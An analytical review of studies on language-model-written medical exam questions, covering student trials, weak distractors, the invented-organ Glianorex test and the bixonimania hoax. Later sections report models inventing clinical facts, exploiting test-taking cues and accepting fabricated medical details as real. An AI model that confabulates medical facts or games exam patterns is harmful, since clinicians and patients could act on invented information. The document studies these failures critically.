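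The filter flagged 15 of the 18 disputed items, reducing the disputed share to 12% among the items that passed. It also flagged almost a third of the sound items.

GPT-4 then tried to repair the 18 disputed items, and a physician judged 11 of the new versions valid. This was easier than the full system's task, because the physicians had already picked out the faulty items. In ordinary use, GPT-4 would receive all 25 flagged items labeled as wrong, including the ten sound ones, and might well damage some of those ten.

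Four of the five models matched the answer key on 78% to 82% of the generated items and on 76% to 80% of the official ones. A developer who saw only these scores would have had no reason to suspect that physicians disputed more than a third of the generated items.

Bedi and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.95 between people's scores on the two kinds of item, which they take as evidence that both kinds measure the same skills. But the correlation is based on five people, some of them practicing physicians and some still students, and almost any two medical tests would rank such a group in a similar order.

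Newer models seem to make fewer outright mistakes. In *A Psychometric Comparison of Faculty-Authored and Large Language Model-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* (Damor, Gill and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 30 items on endodontics, the branch of dentistry that deals with root canals. Two outside specialists, who didn't know who or what had written the items, found no clinical errors. With only 30 items, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%.

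### How far to trust expert ratings

Many studies ask experts to rate items on a scale instead of looking for errors. *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions* (Riehm, Nanji and colleagues, 2026) pooled such ratings from studies published up to November 2024. GPT-4's items scored within 0.13 points of human-written ones on a ten-point scale for relevance, clarity and distractor quality. Each comparison draws on only two studies, and Riehm and colleagues grade the certainty of all their evidence as very low. They found no study that gave students GPT-4's items alongside human-written ones.

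Experts don't agree much about what makes a good item. Linde, Fichter and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions*, asked four experts to rate items on medical imaging and radiotherapy. The intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when raters see the same differences between items and close to 0 when they don't, was 0.18 for suitability for an exam and 0.07 for teaching quality. If raters agree this little, similar average ratings for two sets of items are weak evidence of the quality of either set. Physicians have also given near-perfect ratings to items about the invented Glianorex.

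Students' beliefs about who wrote a question can also change how they rate it. Laupichler, Eigster and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, gave 145 second-year students in Bonn a practice test in neurophysiology with 20 items from a faculty member and 20 from GPT-4o. They divided the items into two blocks, each with half its items from either source, but told students that a medical educator had written one block and ChatGPT the other. Students rated the wording lower in the block labeled as ChatGPT's, regardless of who had written the item. The effect was small, with all the average ratings for wording between 5.4 and 5.9 out of 7.

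The label may not explain the whole effect. Each item seems to have carried the same label for every student, so those labeled "ChatGPT" may have included some clumsier ones. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about reviews in which experts know they are reading machine-generated questions.

Guessing an item's source is also a poor test of its quality. In the endodontics study, ten reviewers tried to say which items came from Claude, and on average they were right only about 29% of the time. Damor and colleagues conclude that the reviewers couldn't tell Claude's items from the faculty's, but in that case they should have been right about half the time. The lower score suggests that they did notice a difference and misinterpreted it, perhaps because they took the more polished items for the faculty's.

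### Trials in which students answered both kinds

Linde and colleagues ran the most carefully matched trial, in Cologne in 2025. Specialists wrote one item on each of 24 topics in radiology, nuclear medicine and radiation oncology. GPT-4o then wrote items on the same learning objectives and was instructed to aim for similar difficulty. The researchers generated two drafts per topic and used the second if the first was unsuitable. For two topics, both drafts were unsuitable, so they prompted GPT-4o again. A group of 82 students and 46 physicians took all 48 items as a voluntary mock exam. The mean difficulty index was 0.65 for the human-written items and 0.67 for GPT-4o's, and discrimination was 0.27 and 0.29. Neither difference was statistically significant.

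Hölzing, Meynhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology*, also found no significant difference between faculty and model questions, in a regular course exam that 157 students took in Würzburg. They had fine-tuned (further trained) an older GPT model on the department's lecture slides, publications and past exam questions. The paper gives the base model as GPT-4 in one place and GPT-3.5 Turbo in another. Faculty and the model each wrote 15 items, with a mean difficulty index of 0.81 for the faculty's and 0.79 for the model's.

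However, both sets were poor at separating strong students from weak ones, with mean discrimination indices of 0.09 and 0.08. Hölzing and colleagues dropped one faculty item from the analysis because its discrimination was −0.22, but kept three generated items with slightly negative values. Restoring the faculty item would lower the faculty average to about 0.07. The model's questions matched the faculty's, but that was not a demanding standard on this exam.

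In other trials the generated items were clearly easier. Damor and colleagues gave 100 dental interns 30 items written by Claude and 30 written by two faculty members to the same structural rules. They used every item Claude produced, unedited. The median difficulty index was 0.840 for Claude's items and 0.715 for the faculty's. Claude's items also discriminated less well, by 0.16 on average (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.27).

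Some of the gap in discrimination follows from the gap in difficulty, because easy items have a lower maximum discrimination index, whoever writes them. If 84 of 100 interns answer an item correctly, 16 get it wrong. Even if all 16 are in the bottom group of 27, the other 11 in that group got it right, so the index can't exceed (27 − 11) / 27, or 0.59. An item with a difficulty index of 0.715 could in principle reach 1.

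The Bonn students found GPT-4o's items much easier than their teacher's. On the scale used here, where higher values mean easier items, the difficulty index was 0.48 for the teacher's items and 0.77 for GPT-4o's. The paper's charts reverse this scale, with 0 meaning that everyone answered correctly and 1 that nobody did, so their values have been subtracted from 1. Discrimination was almost identical, at 0.30 for the teacher's items and 0.29 for GPT-4o's. Laupichler and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o kept to one topic per item while the teacher combined several, and that the topic list they gave it was too broad to prompt deeper questions.

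Anschuetz, Stricker and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented versus expert-authored multiple-choice questions*, tested items drafted by GPT-4o in the Swiss national exam in gynecology and obstetrics, which 304 doctors took and which mattered to their careers. GPT-4o drafted 90 items. Half failed the initial screening, most often because they were too simple or had structural flaws such as giveaway options. A review board that didn't know which items were generated approved 23 of the remaining 45, and the exam committee used 12. Candidates answered 84.7% of these correctly, compared with 73.5% for 14 new items by experts and 69.4% for 89 items from the existing bank. Item discrimination was about the same for all three groups.

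The exception is a study of family doctors in Singapore. In *Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine*, Sze, Lim and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5.1 draft 30 items, edited them, and gave them to 73 doctors along with 30 items that educators had written on the same topics. The doctors got 19.1 of the 30 generated items right, compared with 21.1 of the educators' items. The generated items were also worse at separating stronger doctors from weaker ones. Their mean discrimination was 0.09, against 0.18 for the educators' items, and on six of them the stronger doctors tended to do worse than the weaker ones. The doctors still rated both kinds about equally for difficulty, clarity and relevance.

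An older trial's discrimination results were in the same direction. Knight, McGee and Malau-Aduli (2026), in *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education*, used items that Microsoft Copilot, then based on GPT-4, wrote in March 2024. The table covers all seven trials. The trials calculated discrimination differently, so the discrimination figures are comparable only within a row.

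| Trial | Generator | Items, human / generated | What happened to the drafts | Difficulty index, human / generated | Discrimination, human / generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linde and colleagues | GPT-4o | 24 / 24 | Chosen from two or more per topic | 0.65 / 0.67 | 0.27 / 0.29 |
| Hölzing and colleagues | Fine-tuned GPT | 14 / 15 | Specialist review | 0.81 / 0.79 | 0.09 / 0.08 |
| Damor and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 / 30 | All used unedited | 0.715 / 0.840 (medians) | Generated lower by 0.16 |
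| Laupichler and colleagues | GPT-4o | 20 / 20 | Accuracy check, no changes | 0.48 / 0.77 | 0.30 / 0.29 |
| Anschuetz and colleagues | GPT-4o | 14 / 12 | 90 screened and revised down to 12 | 0.735 / 0.847 | 0.19 / 0.24 (junior candidates) |
| Sze and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.1 | 30 / 30 | Edited | 0.70 / 0.64 | 0.18 / 0.09 |
| Knight and colleagues | Copilot (GPT-4) | 25 / 25 | 25 chosen from 120 | 0.59 / 0.66 | 0.29 / 0.19 |

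The wider literature is just as mixed. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* (Zouakia, Szymczak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 72 studies published up to May 2026. Experts evaluated the material in 56 of them, usually in panels of ten or fewer, and students evaluated it in 25. Several of the studies that compared difficulty found generated items easier, and one found them much harder. Discrimination was generally acceptable but sometimes lower than for faculty items. Only two of the studies used a GPT-5 model, so most of this evidence is about systems that developers have since replaced.

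### Distractors that nobody chooses

Weak distractors are the most consistent complaint. Only four of the studies that Zouakia and colleagues reviewed measured how distractors performed, and the review cites all four as examples of high rates of non-functioning distractors.

Five of Claude's 30 endodontics items had no functioning distractor, compared with none of the faculty's. Another 14 had only one out of three, which makes a four-option item work much like a choice between two. Outside specialists had passed these same items without objection, but they were checking whether the items were correct, which doesn't show whether students would find the wrong options plausible.

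In Switzerland, heavy review didn't solve the problem of weak distractors. Eleven of the 12 generated items had a single correct answer, and six of those 11 had no functioning distractor when specialist candidates answered them. Only five of the 56 bank items had no functioning distractor, but those items had already been used in earlier exams and revised. The same was true of two of the experts' 11 new items, and the difference between six and two could easily be chance.

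Human writers produce plenty of dead options too. In the pediatrics trial, 35% of the human-written distractors were non-functioning, compared with 47% of Copilot's.

A count of non-functioning distractors partly repeats what the difficulty index already shows. Each functioning distractor needs at least 5% of the test-takers, so:

functioning distractors ≤ (1 − difficulty index) / 0.05

A distractor counts as functioning if at least 5% of examinees choose it, so an item that 90% of students answer correctly can have at most two functioning distractors, however well its wrong options are written. If none of an item's three distractors functions, at most four of 100 interns chose each one, and at most 12 answered incorrectly. All five of Claude's items with no functioning distractor must therefore have had a difficulty index (the proportion of correct answers) of at least 0.88.

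This makes the cause hard to identify. If every student in a class has learned to recognize Hashimoto thyroiditis, no one will choose the three distractors in the thyroid item from the start of this report, even though they are sound. Implausible distractors, such as a broken wrist, a snakebite and a cold, would produce the same result. Damor and colleagues favor weak distractors as the explanation, because teachers know which mistakes their own students make and a model has no such record. That is plausible, but their data can't separate weak distractors from easy stems.

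The Singapore results are more informative because the generated items there were harder, so easiness can't explain their dead distractors. Of the 30 generated items, 17 had three or four dead distractors out of four, compared with 13 of the educators' items. The difference was not statistically significant. If it is real, wrong answers to the generated items were concentrated on a single distractor, as would be expected if that option were nearly as good as the keyed answer, or better. Five of the six generated items on which stronger doctors did worse had this pattern. Having more than one correct answer was also the most common fault that physicians found in *QUEST-AI*, and the most common one in the manual review of PubHealthBench. When a model generates a distractor meant to be tempting, the result may be an option that few examinees choose or one that is also correct.

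### Why the trials disagree

Curation may explain why the studies differ on difficulty, but more review doesn't necessarily make items harder. The Cologne team could replace bad drafts and found no difference in difficulty, while the endodontics team used every draft and found a large difference. The Swiss items went through by far the most review and were still easier than the experts' items. Reviewers are good at removing mistakes, but they may even make the remaining set easier, since a board that dislikes complicated or ambiguous drafts will tend to keep simple ones. Anschuetz and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and it resembles the way agreement filters discard hard items.

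The instructions given to the model may matter more. In Cologne, GPT-4o received a learning objective and a specification taken from the specialist's finished item, so a person had already decided what was worth asking. The Bonn team worked from a list of 20 broad topics, and its generated items were the easiest relative to the human-written ones.

The Cologne design may also have made the two kinds of item look more alike than they were, because students answered both items on each topic in the same sitting. In the example pair that Linde and colleagues print, the correct answer to both items is that follow-up after radiotherapy is for detecting a recurrence early and managing side effects. A student who had worked out one answer could use it for the other.

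Across the seven trials, average difficulty varied more for human-written items than for generated ones, with the index ranging from 0.48 to 0.81 for human items and from 0.64 to 0.85 for generated items. The students also differed between trials, so the ranges aren't strictly comparable. Still, the large gap in Bonn is partly due to the one teacher who wrote all the human items and evidently made them hard. If another teacher had written easier items, the same GPT-4o items might have matched them in difficulty.

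Most of these tests also didn't count toward anything. Students who volunteer for a mock exam may be keener than their classmates, and some will hurry or guess when nothing is at stake. Careless answers weaken discrimination for both kinds of item, which makes real differences harder to see. Low stakes can't account for the whole pattern, though, because the two trials in real exams had different results. The Würzburg trial found no difference in difficulty, while the Swiss trial found a clear one.

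### What 24 pairs can and cannot rule out

Some of the disagreement disappears once the uncertainty is taken into account. In Cologne, difficulty varied a good deal from item to item, with standard deviations of 0.22 for the human-written items and 0.20 for GPT-4o's. The 95% margin of error for the difference between the two averages is therefore:

2.01 × √(0.22² / 24 + 0.20² / 24) ≈ 0.12

The observed difference was 0.02, so the interval runs from about −0.10 to +0.14. Items that GPT-4o writes in this way could be anywhere from 10 percentage points harder than the specialists' items to 14 points easier. The Cologne data are therefore compatible with a difference as large as the 0.125 found in the endodontics trial, even though the two trials appear to have opposite results.

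A non-significant result means only that the data are compatible with no difference. To show equivalence, researchers would have to specify beforehand the largest difference they would tolerate, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. If they tolerated a difference of 0.05 in either direction, and the items varied as much as those in Cologne, they would need about 136 of each kind just to reduce the margin of error to 0.05.

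Recruiting more students would hardly help, because it would make the difficulty index for each of the 48 items more precise but leave only 24 items written by GPT-4o. Linde and colleagues calculated how many participants they needed for a 95% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. But their main analysis compared items, and with 24 of each kind, the chance of detecting such a difference was only about 40%. Comparing the items pair by pair might have raised that chance somewhat.

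The result of the Singapore study depends on whether the researchers compare doctors' scores or individual items. When Sze and colleagues compared the 73 doctors' two scores, the generated items were clearly harder, by 1.97 marks out of 30 (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 2.72). When they compared the 30 generated items with the 30 others, the same data gave a non-significant difference, with an interval from 19 percentage points harder to 6 points easier. Both calculations are correct. The first shows that this particular set of 30 generated items was harder than the other set. The second tests whether another 30 generated items would also be harder, which is still unknown.

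The Swiss result is open to the same doubt. Anschuetz and colleagues treated the 304 candidates as the sample, which makes the 11-point gap between the generated items and the experts' new items look very secure. If difficulty varied as much from item to item as it did in Cologne, the margin of error for comparing 12 items with 14 would be about 16 points. The Bonn and endodontics teams compared items with items, so their evidence that generated items tend to be easy is stronger.

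### From students to models

Student trials are a good way to find out whether an item is sound. If strong students choose the key and weaker ones spread their answers across the distractors, the key is probably right and the stem probably makes sense. Developers of synthetic benchmarks could learn a lot from such trials, but none of the seven tested items from an existing benchmark. Each tested 12 to 30 generated items, most of which people had selected, checked or edited. A benchmark of thousands of lightly reviewed items is probably more like the unedited endodontics set.

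Even a full set of good student results would not show what an item measures in a language model. An item's discrimination only shows how far students who do well on it also do well on the rest of the test. It reflects how knowledge varies among those students, who are mostly in the same year of the same course. Testing whether items that are hard for people are also hard for models requires data from both.

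Suppose the thyroid item had an unusually long key. Most students who knew about thyroid disease would choose it for the right reason, and most of those who didn't would be tempted to choose depression, so the item would have an acceptable difficulty index and good discrimination. A model that had learned to favor the longest option would also choose the key and get the same mark as a student who understood the blood tests.

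## Experiments with invented organs and diseases

Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, tested whether language models answer from medical knowledge by asking them about the Glianorex, an organ that a physician invented for the experiment. Someone relying on memory alone should get about a quarter of the four-option questions right. Fourteen language models averaged 63.8%.

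Griot and colleagues conclude that the models relied heavily on superficial patterns and test-taking strategies. The models' scores are clear enough, but this conclusion depends on several assumptions, not all of which hold.

### A textbook for an organ that does not exist

The physician wrote a short overview of the Glianorex that covered its discovery, anatomy, hormones, receptors, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both models from 2024, each expanded the overview into a textbook of about 35,000 words. Each model drafted a table of contents, which the physician checked, and then wrote the subsections one at a time. Every subsection prompt included the overview and the table of contents to keep the text consistent.

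The same two models wrote the items. Each prompt contained a passage from the model's own textbook and an instruction to write "a very complicated multiple-choice question requiring multiple steps of reasoning". GPT-4 Turbo produced 264 items and Claude 224, and each model then translated its items into French.

One of GPT-4 Turbo's vignettes describes a 45-year-old man who works night shifts and is in hospital with severe mood swings and tremors. He gets little exercise, drinks alcohol, eats processed food that is low in micronutrients and has a family history of "Emotional Intensity Disease". The item asks for the best combination of assessment and treatment. In shortened form, the options are:

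> A. Marker tests, a diet rich in Omega-stabilin, no alcohol and a CSRS evaluation
>
> B. Protein and marker tests, then surgery
>
> C. Marker tests, a Nutrilyte supplement, an exercise plan, no alcohol, a circadian strategy and stress management
>
> D. Marker tests, a digestive tract assessment and a Neurexin transplant

The key is C.

Because language models wrote both the books and the questions, Griot and colleagues took several precautions. They used two generators to guard against results that depended on one model's quirks, and gave both the same basic facts through the physician's overview. They specified a random sex and an age between 12 and 90 in half the prompts, and shuffled the options to prevent a lopsided answer key like the one VietMed-MCQ's developers had to correct. People checked samples of the books, items and translations, and found eight items, four in each language,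 that made no sense without the source passage.

Two physicians who had taken at least one step of the USMLE in the previous five years rated 100 of the English items. Their average ratings were 6.94 and 6.86 out of 7, which Griot and colleagues describe as comparable to board-examination standards. But the scale measured only the quality of the English, from "Impossible to understand" to "USMLE level", so high ratings are not evidence that the distractors were plausible or that the answer keys were right.

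Griot and colleagues acknowledge that subsections written separately could contradict each other, which might leave a question with more than one defensible answer. A check of several chapters found only small problems, such as slightly different descriptions of the organ's location. They argue that contradictions shouldn't affect the models, because the models never saw the books. If anything, contradictions would lower the scores, since an inconsistent answer key is harder to guess.

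### What the models and physicians scored

The same two physicians answered the 100 items, and each got 27% right. The 95% confidence interval for each score is about 18% to 36%, so the result is compatible with blind guessing. The physicians reported that they guessed because the items depended on fictional terms and often tested recall.

The 14 models averaged 65.7% in English and 61.8% in French. GPT-4o had the best English score, about 73%, and Mistral 7B, a small open model, had the worst, about 57%. All the models are now old. The newest, DeepSeek-V3-0324 from March 2025, scored 70.1% across both languages, about the same as the best earlier models.

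Griot and colleagues also gave DeepSeek an options-only test, in which they removed the stem and left the four options. They ran each version with and without an instruction to reason step by step:

| | Full item | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 70.1% | 46.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning first | 70.3% | 45.5% |

Chance is 25%, so the direct answers to the full items were 45.1 points above chance and the options-only answers were 21.5 points above it:

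(46.5 − 25) / (70.1 − 25) = 21.5 / 45.1 ≈ 0.48

With only the options, DeepSeek therefore kept about 48% of its above-chance score. Clues in the options may account for a different share of its success on the full items. The model may not use those clues when it also has the stem, or the stem and the options may each reveal the answers to the same questions.

The main clues seem to have been the content and wording of the options, not their length. The options DeepSeek chose were not significantly longer than the ones it rejected. Since it chose the key on most of the full items, the keys probably weren't much longer than the distractors either.

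### How DeepSeek explained its answers

Griot and colleagues read some of DeepSeek's step-by-step reasoning and found three recurring patterns, though they don't report how often each occurred.

The model sometimes made up facts. One trace about a disease called autoimmune Glianorexiditis included the claim that "Glianorex Imagery Sonography (GIS) is the most specific and helpful diagnostic tool", supposedly because the scan shows inflamed tissue directly. Nothing in the prompt supported this claim, and it led to a wrong answer.

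In other cases, DeepSeek used knowledge of real medicine. In a trace about "Glianorex degeneration", it identified the condition as fictional and relied on clues in the question and on "general medical principles". This approach sometimes worked but often failed. For example, the model wrongly applied genetic risk factors for real autoimmune diseases to Glianorexiditis.

The model also used test-taking strategies. One trace included the claim that highly specific answers "are often correct when other choices are generic". In another, the model favored option D because it looked the most "constructed", as correct answers on exams tend to look.

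These explanations are weak evidence of how DeepSeek chose its answers. Writing out the reasoning hardly changed its accuracy, and its answers with and without reasoning agreed well beyond chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.68 in English and 0.65 in French). The model may often have favored an option from the start and then produced an argument for it.

### Does the score show pattern recognition?

The argument for pattern recognition is that no model can know anything about the Glianorex, so an above-chance score must come from pattern recognition and test-taking skill, not medical knowledge. If so, scores on real medical examinations probably come partly from the same skills.

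The first step appears sound for the 14 original models. It is less certain for DeepSeek, because that model is newer and the items are public. But if DeepSeek had memorized the answers, it should have done much better than the earlier models.

The second step is doubtful, because someone who knows nothing about the Glianorex may still know something that helps them answer. In the night-shift item, a person who knows that night work disrupts sleep and that alcohol can cause tremors has a good reason to prefer option C to a transplant. Griot and colleagues partly concede this when they say that the physician's overview inevitably reflects the physician's biases, which could help explain why the models had some success by applying common medical patterns.

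The physicians' scores suggest that knowledge of real medicine doesn't fully explain the models' performance. Both physicians presumably knew far more medicine than Mistral 7B, yet even the top of their confidence interval, 36%, is well below the model's score of 57%. But only two physicians took the test, and people who resort to guessing on an unfamiliar test may not look hard for faint clues. Their results show that the questions weren't easy for every medically trained reader, but they don't show what the models used to answer them.

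The third step uses "pattern recognition" to mean several different things. A model gets the same score whether it chooses option C because the option repeats the themes of the stem, because the option looks like a typical exam answer, or because the illness resembles a real one. If the stem gives the answer away, the item is faulty. Preferring answers that look typical is a test-taking trick, but doctors routinely compare unfamiliar illnesses with known ones.

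The fourth step is the weakest, because language models wrote every Glianorex item. In trials, students never chose many of the generated distractors, and nobody has tested whether the Glianorex distractors were better. Examination items written by people may give away less about the answer. Options-only tests on real examinations could check this.

The result is more directly relevant to other synthetic benchmarks, which developers build similarly. Suppose a model scores 85% on generated endocrinology items. The usual correction for guessing assumes a model with no knowledge would score 25%, which gives a corrected score of (85 − 25) / 75, or 80%. If a model with no knowledge could score 64%, as on the Glianorex, the corrected score would be (85 − 64) / 36, or about 58%. The right baseline for endocrinology is unknown and probably depends on the generator, but there is little reason to assume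 it is 25%.

### Rival explanations

One possible explanation is that language models make things up in similar ways because they learn from much of the same text. For example, GPT-4 Turbo's items mention a hormone called Neurostabilin. Another model might guess that a hormone with that name calms the emotions, for the same reasons GPT-4 Turbo thought of it. It would then be predicting what a language model would invent. This could also explain why physicians, who don't make things up in the same way, did so much worse.

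The two sets of items provide a limited check on this idea. If each generator had strong habits of its own, GPT-4 Turbo should have scored higher on its own items than on Claude's. It scored 65% on its own English items and 69% on Claude's, a difference that could be due to chance. Experiments designed to measure self-bias can test this better. Comparing two generators also can't rule out habits that most language models share, because those would raise scores on both sets.

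Real medicine can also make some fictional answers more likely than others, because invented diseases are seldom completely new. A model that writes a chapter on autoimmune Glianorexiditis will probably draw on what it has learned about real autoimmune diseases, and a model that answers questions about the chapter can use the same knowledge.

The stem may also give away the correct answer. In the night-shift item, option C addresses nearly everything the stem mentions, with a circadian strategy for the night work, exercise for the inactivity, a supplement for the poor diet and stopping alcohol for the drinking. A reader could match these to the stem without knowing any medicine.

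Adding the stem raised DeepSeek's score by 23.6 points. If DeepSeek had never learned anything about the Glianorex, the stem must have supplied useful information or prompted an inference from something else it had learned. Some of this help may be legitimate, because a vignette is supposed to contain facts that a test-taker needs. But a well-made item about the Glianorex should also require facts from the textbook, and the models answered without them.

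More than one explanation can apply to the same item. Option C matches the stem, makes medical sense and may also be the sort of answer that language models tend to write. Nobody can separate these explanations by inspecting finished items.

### A control with random facts

Researchers could separate them by choosing the fictional facts at random. For example, the physician's overview could leave a blank for how a Glianorex hormone affects the pulse when someone is frightened. Before anyone wrote the textbook, a random draw would determine whether the hormone raises the pulse, lowers it, makes it irregular or has no effect.

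Adrenaline raises the pulse in real medicine, so a reader with medical knowledge would expect it to rise here, and other language models might well give the same answer. But the random draw would make that answer correct only a quarter of the time, so neither medical knowledge nor a tendency among models to invent similar facts could help on average.

The item would need the same four options whichever one was correct, so that the writer couldn't word the key more carefully than the distractors. The stem would also have to stay the same. A model that hadn't read the textbook should then average 25%. Researchers could reintroduce the possible clues in stages:

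| How the items are made | Clues available without the textbook |
|---|---|
| Random facts, with a fixed stem and fixed options | None, so the expected score is 25% |
| Random facts and fixed options, but a model writes the stem knowing the key | Leaks in the stem |
| Random facts, but a model writes both the stem and the options | The above, plus wording that marks the key |
| A physician chooses the facts | The above, plus real medicine |
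| A language model invents the facts | The above, plus shared habits of invention |

The increase from one row to the next would give a rough estimate of how much each kind of clue contributes. Because clues can overlap, the estimate would depend on the order in which researchers add them. Researchers could also give some models the textbook. The gain over models that hadn't seen it would show how well a model can learn and apply unfamiliar medicine, which is closer to what most people want to know.

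Nobody seems to have published this control for medical items. The closest experiment, *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025), is on other subjects. GPT-4o invented events, wrote about them in the style of news articles, blogs and other web pages, and then wrote questions about the documents. The prompts included some unusual words and a year to make the events more varied, but the facts still came from GPT-4o.

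GPT-4o then tried to answer each question twice, once "blind", with only the question, and once with the document as well. Kirchenbauer and colleagues built their multiple-choice tests from only the questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer blind. This removed many guessable questions, but another model might guess some that GPT-4o couldn't. The blind check also left out the answer options, so the distractors in the multiple-choice tests could still have made the right answers easier to guess.

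Even so, some of their results suggested that models trained on the documents learned the general character of the fiction as well as its individual facts. If they did, familiarity with how one language model makes things up can help another answer questions about the first model's inventions. This partly supports the shared-habits explanation, although the subject wasn't medicine.

Griot and colleagues propose testing models on real clinical knowledge published after their training data ended. This would be useful but wouldn't settle the argument, because the result of a new drug trial may be unsurprising. A model that had never seen the trial could still use older medical knowledge to judge some answers likelier than others.

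### The correlation with MedQA

Models that did well on the English Glianorex items also tended to do well on MedQA. Griot and colleagues report an R² of 0.5952, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77. A straight line relating the two scores therefore accounts for about 60% of the variation between models, though this doesn't mean that 60% of a model's MedQA score comes from pattern recognition.

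The R² estimate is also imprecise. If it was calculated from all 14 models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.85. That interval is too narrow because its calculation assumes the models are independent, when three are versions of Qwen1.5 and two are further-trained versions of Mistral 7B.

Griot and colleagues suggest that some of the improvement on medical benchmarks may come from better pattern recognition. That would make scores on the two tests correlate, but so would general ability. A stronger model tends to read complicated questions more accurately, draw better inferences and know more medicine. Both tests also use four-option questions, so a model that handles this format badly would score lower on both.

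A stricter analysis would compare models of similar general ability to see whether Glianorex scores still predict MedQA scores. This would require many more than 14 models and their scores on non-medical tests.

Comparing a model with a further-trained version of itself is more informative, because both start with the same general ability. Meerkat 7B is Mistral 7B with extra training on medical multiple-choice questions, some generated from textbooks. Training on such questions evidently raises scores on them. Griot and colleagues report that Meerkat outperformed Mistral by 18.6% on medical benchmarks, while Meditron 7B, which had trained on much more medical text, improved by only 4%.

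Part of Meerkat's improvement on medical benchmarks could be better exam technique. On the English Glianorex items, Meerkat scored about 62% and Mistral about 57%, though this difference could be due to chance. If technique explained all of the improvement, Meerkat's lead on the Glianorex items would probably have been larger, so the practice questions may also have taught it some medicine.

Meerkat scored slightly lower than Mistral in French, at about 49% against 53%. Griot and colleagues report that medical training helped in English but not in French. Their scores are more mixed, since internistai-7b, the other medical version of Mistral, beat Mistral by about six points in English and seven in French.

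### When a model should reject the premise

The Glianorex test gives a model no credit for pointing out that the organ doesn't exist. For the open models, the testing software compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the four options and took the most probable option as the model's answer. Other researchers, by contrast, invent medical details to see whether a model will question them, and they count going along with the invention as a mistake.

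In August 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues published an experiment in which they gave six language models 300 physician-designed patient cases, each with one fabricated detail (Mount Sinai, *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*). The fabricated details included a lab test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign" (HealthDay, *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*).

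The six models often explained the fabricated detail as if it were real. HealthDay reports error rates of 50% to 82% across the models, while Medical Economics (2025) puts the highest at 83%. A one-line warning that the information might be inaccurate cut the errors nearly in half, according to Mount Sinai.

In a later study by the same group, *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the fabricated detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. An added instruction reduced GPT-5's rate to 7.67%. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, so these rates may not apply to current models.

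If a model makes few errors after a warning, it might be recognizing that the term is invented, or the warning might be making it reject anything unfamiliar. Matched cases with real but obscure medical tests would distinguish the two, because an overcautious model would reject many of those as well. A test introduced after the model was trained would be a particularly hard case, because the model may be unable to tell it from a fabrication. The model's best response to either is to say that it doesn't recognize the name.

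*Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) applies the same idea to orthodontics. It tests five models on 100 items, 45 of which name something that doesn't exist. Those 45 are simpler to grade, because any substantive detail about a nonexistent thing must be unsupported. Allaf and Ozcan also grade errors by likely consequences, since a clinician could do more harm by following an invented treatment protocol than by looking for an invented reference.

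*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of how researchers stress-test medical AI, includes *Multi-model assurance analysis*, the 2025 article by Omar and colleagues on the six models. The review classifies their experiment as unlike real-world use because it involves intentional misrepresentation. This is a fair reason not to treat 50% or 82% as the error rate in ordinary consultations. But medical notes do contain misheard names and copied mistakes, so a question can realistically contain a false detail.

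The two types of test can reward opposite behavior. DeepSeek identified "Glianorex degeneration" as fictional and still used general medical principles to work toward an answer. That strategy can earn marks on the Glianorex test, but confidently recommending a treatment on the same basis would be a serious mistake if a doctor had asked about a patient. Training a model to do better on invented-condition benchmarks like this one might therefore make it more likely to answer questions it should challenge.

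### How an invented disease becomes known

Invented diseases are useful for testing only until they appear in models' training data. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) separates newly made synthetic claims from fictional ones that have probably appeared in training data. Its fictional medical claims come from existing sources, including a printed guide to imaginary diseases. A model could correctly state what a drug treats in a story and still classify the drug as fictional.

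Bixonimania, a made-up skin condition, shows how an invention can move from one group to the other. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, created it to teach students how information gets into language models. People with bixonimania supposedly develop sore eyes and discolored eyelids from the blue light of screens.

In early 2024 the team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that haven't been peer reviewed). They left obvious clues that the disease was a hoax. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", at least one paper included a statement that the whole paper was made up, and the acknowledgments thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

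Chatbots were repeating the claims by April 2024. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania an "intriguing and relatively rare condition" and that Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. Some users had asked about the disease by name, others only about discolored eyelids. Getting the diagnosis from symptoms alone usually took some persistence. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalls that a chatbot would first suggest conjunctivitis, allergies and other conditions, and mention bixonimania only after ruling them out.

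Osmanovic Thunström designed the hoax to show how training data shapes a model's answers, but she also points out that chatbots can search the web. Web searches more likely explain the earliest responses, because the first blog post appeared in mid-March 2024 and developers usually stop collecting training data months before they release a model. An invented disease can therefore appear in the answers of a chatbot with web access within weeks, long before it could affect a new model through training.

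An article in a peer-reviewed journal then cited one of the hoax preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. The journal retracted the article in March 2026, and the preprint server withdrew both preprints. After *Nature* reported on the experiment in April 2026, several chatbots began to give corrected answers.

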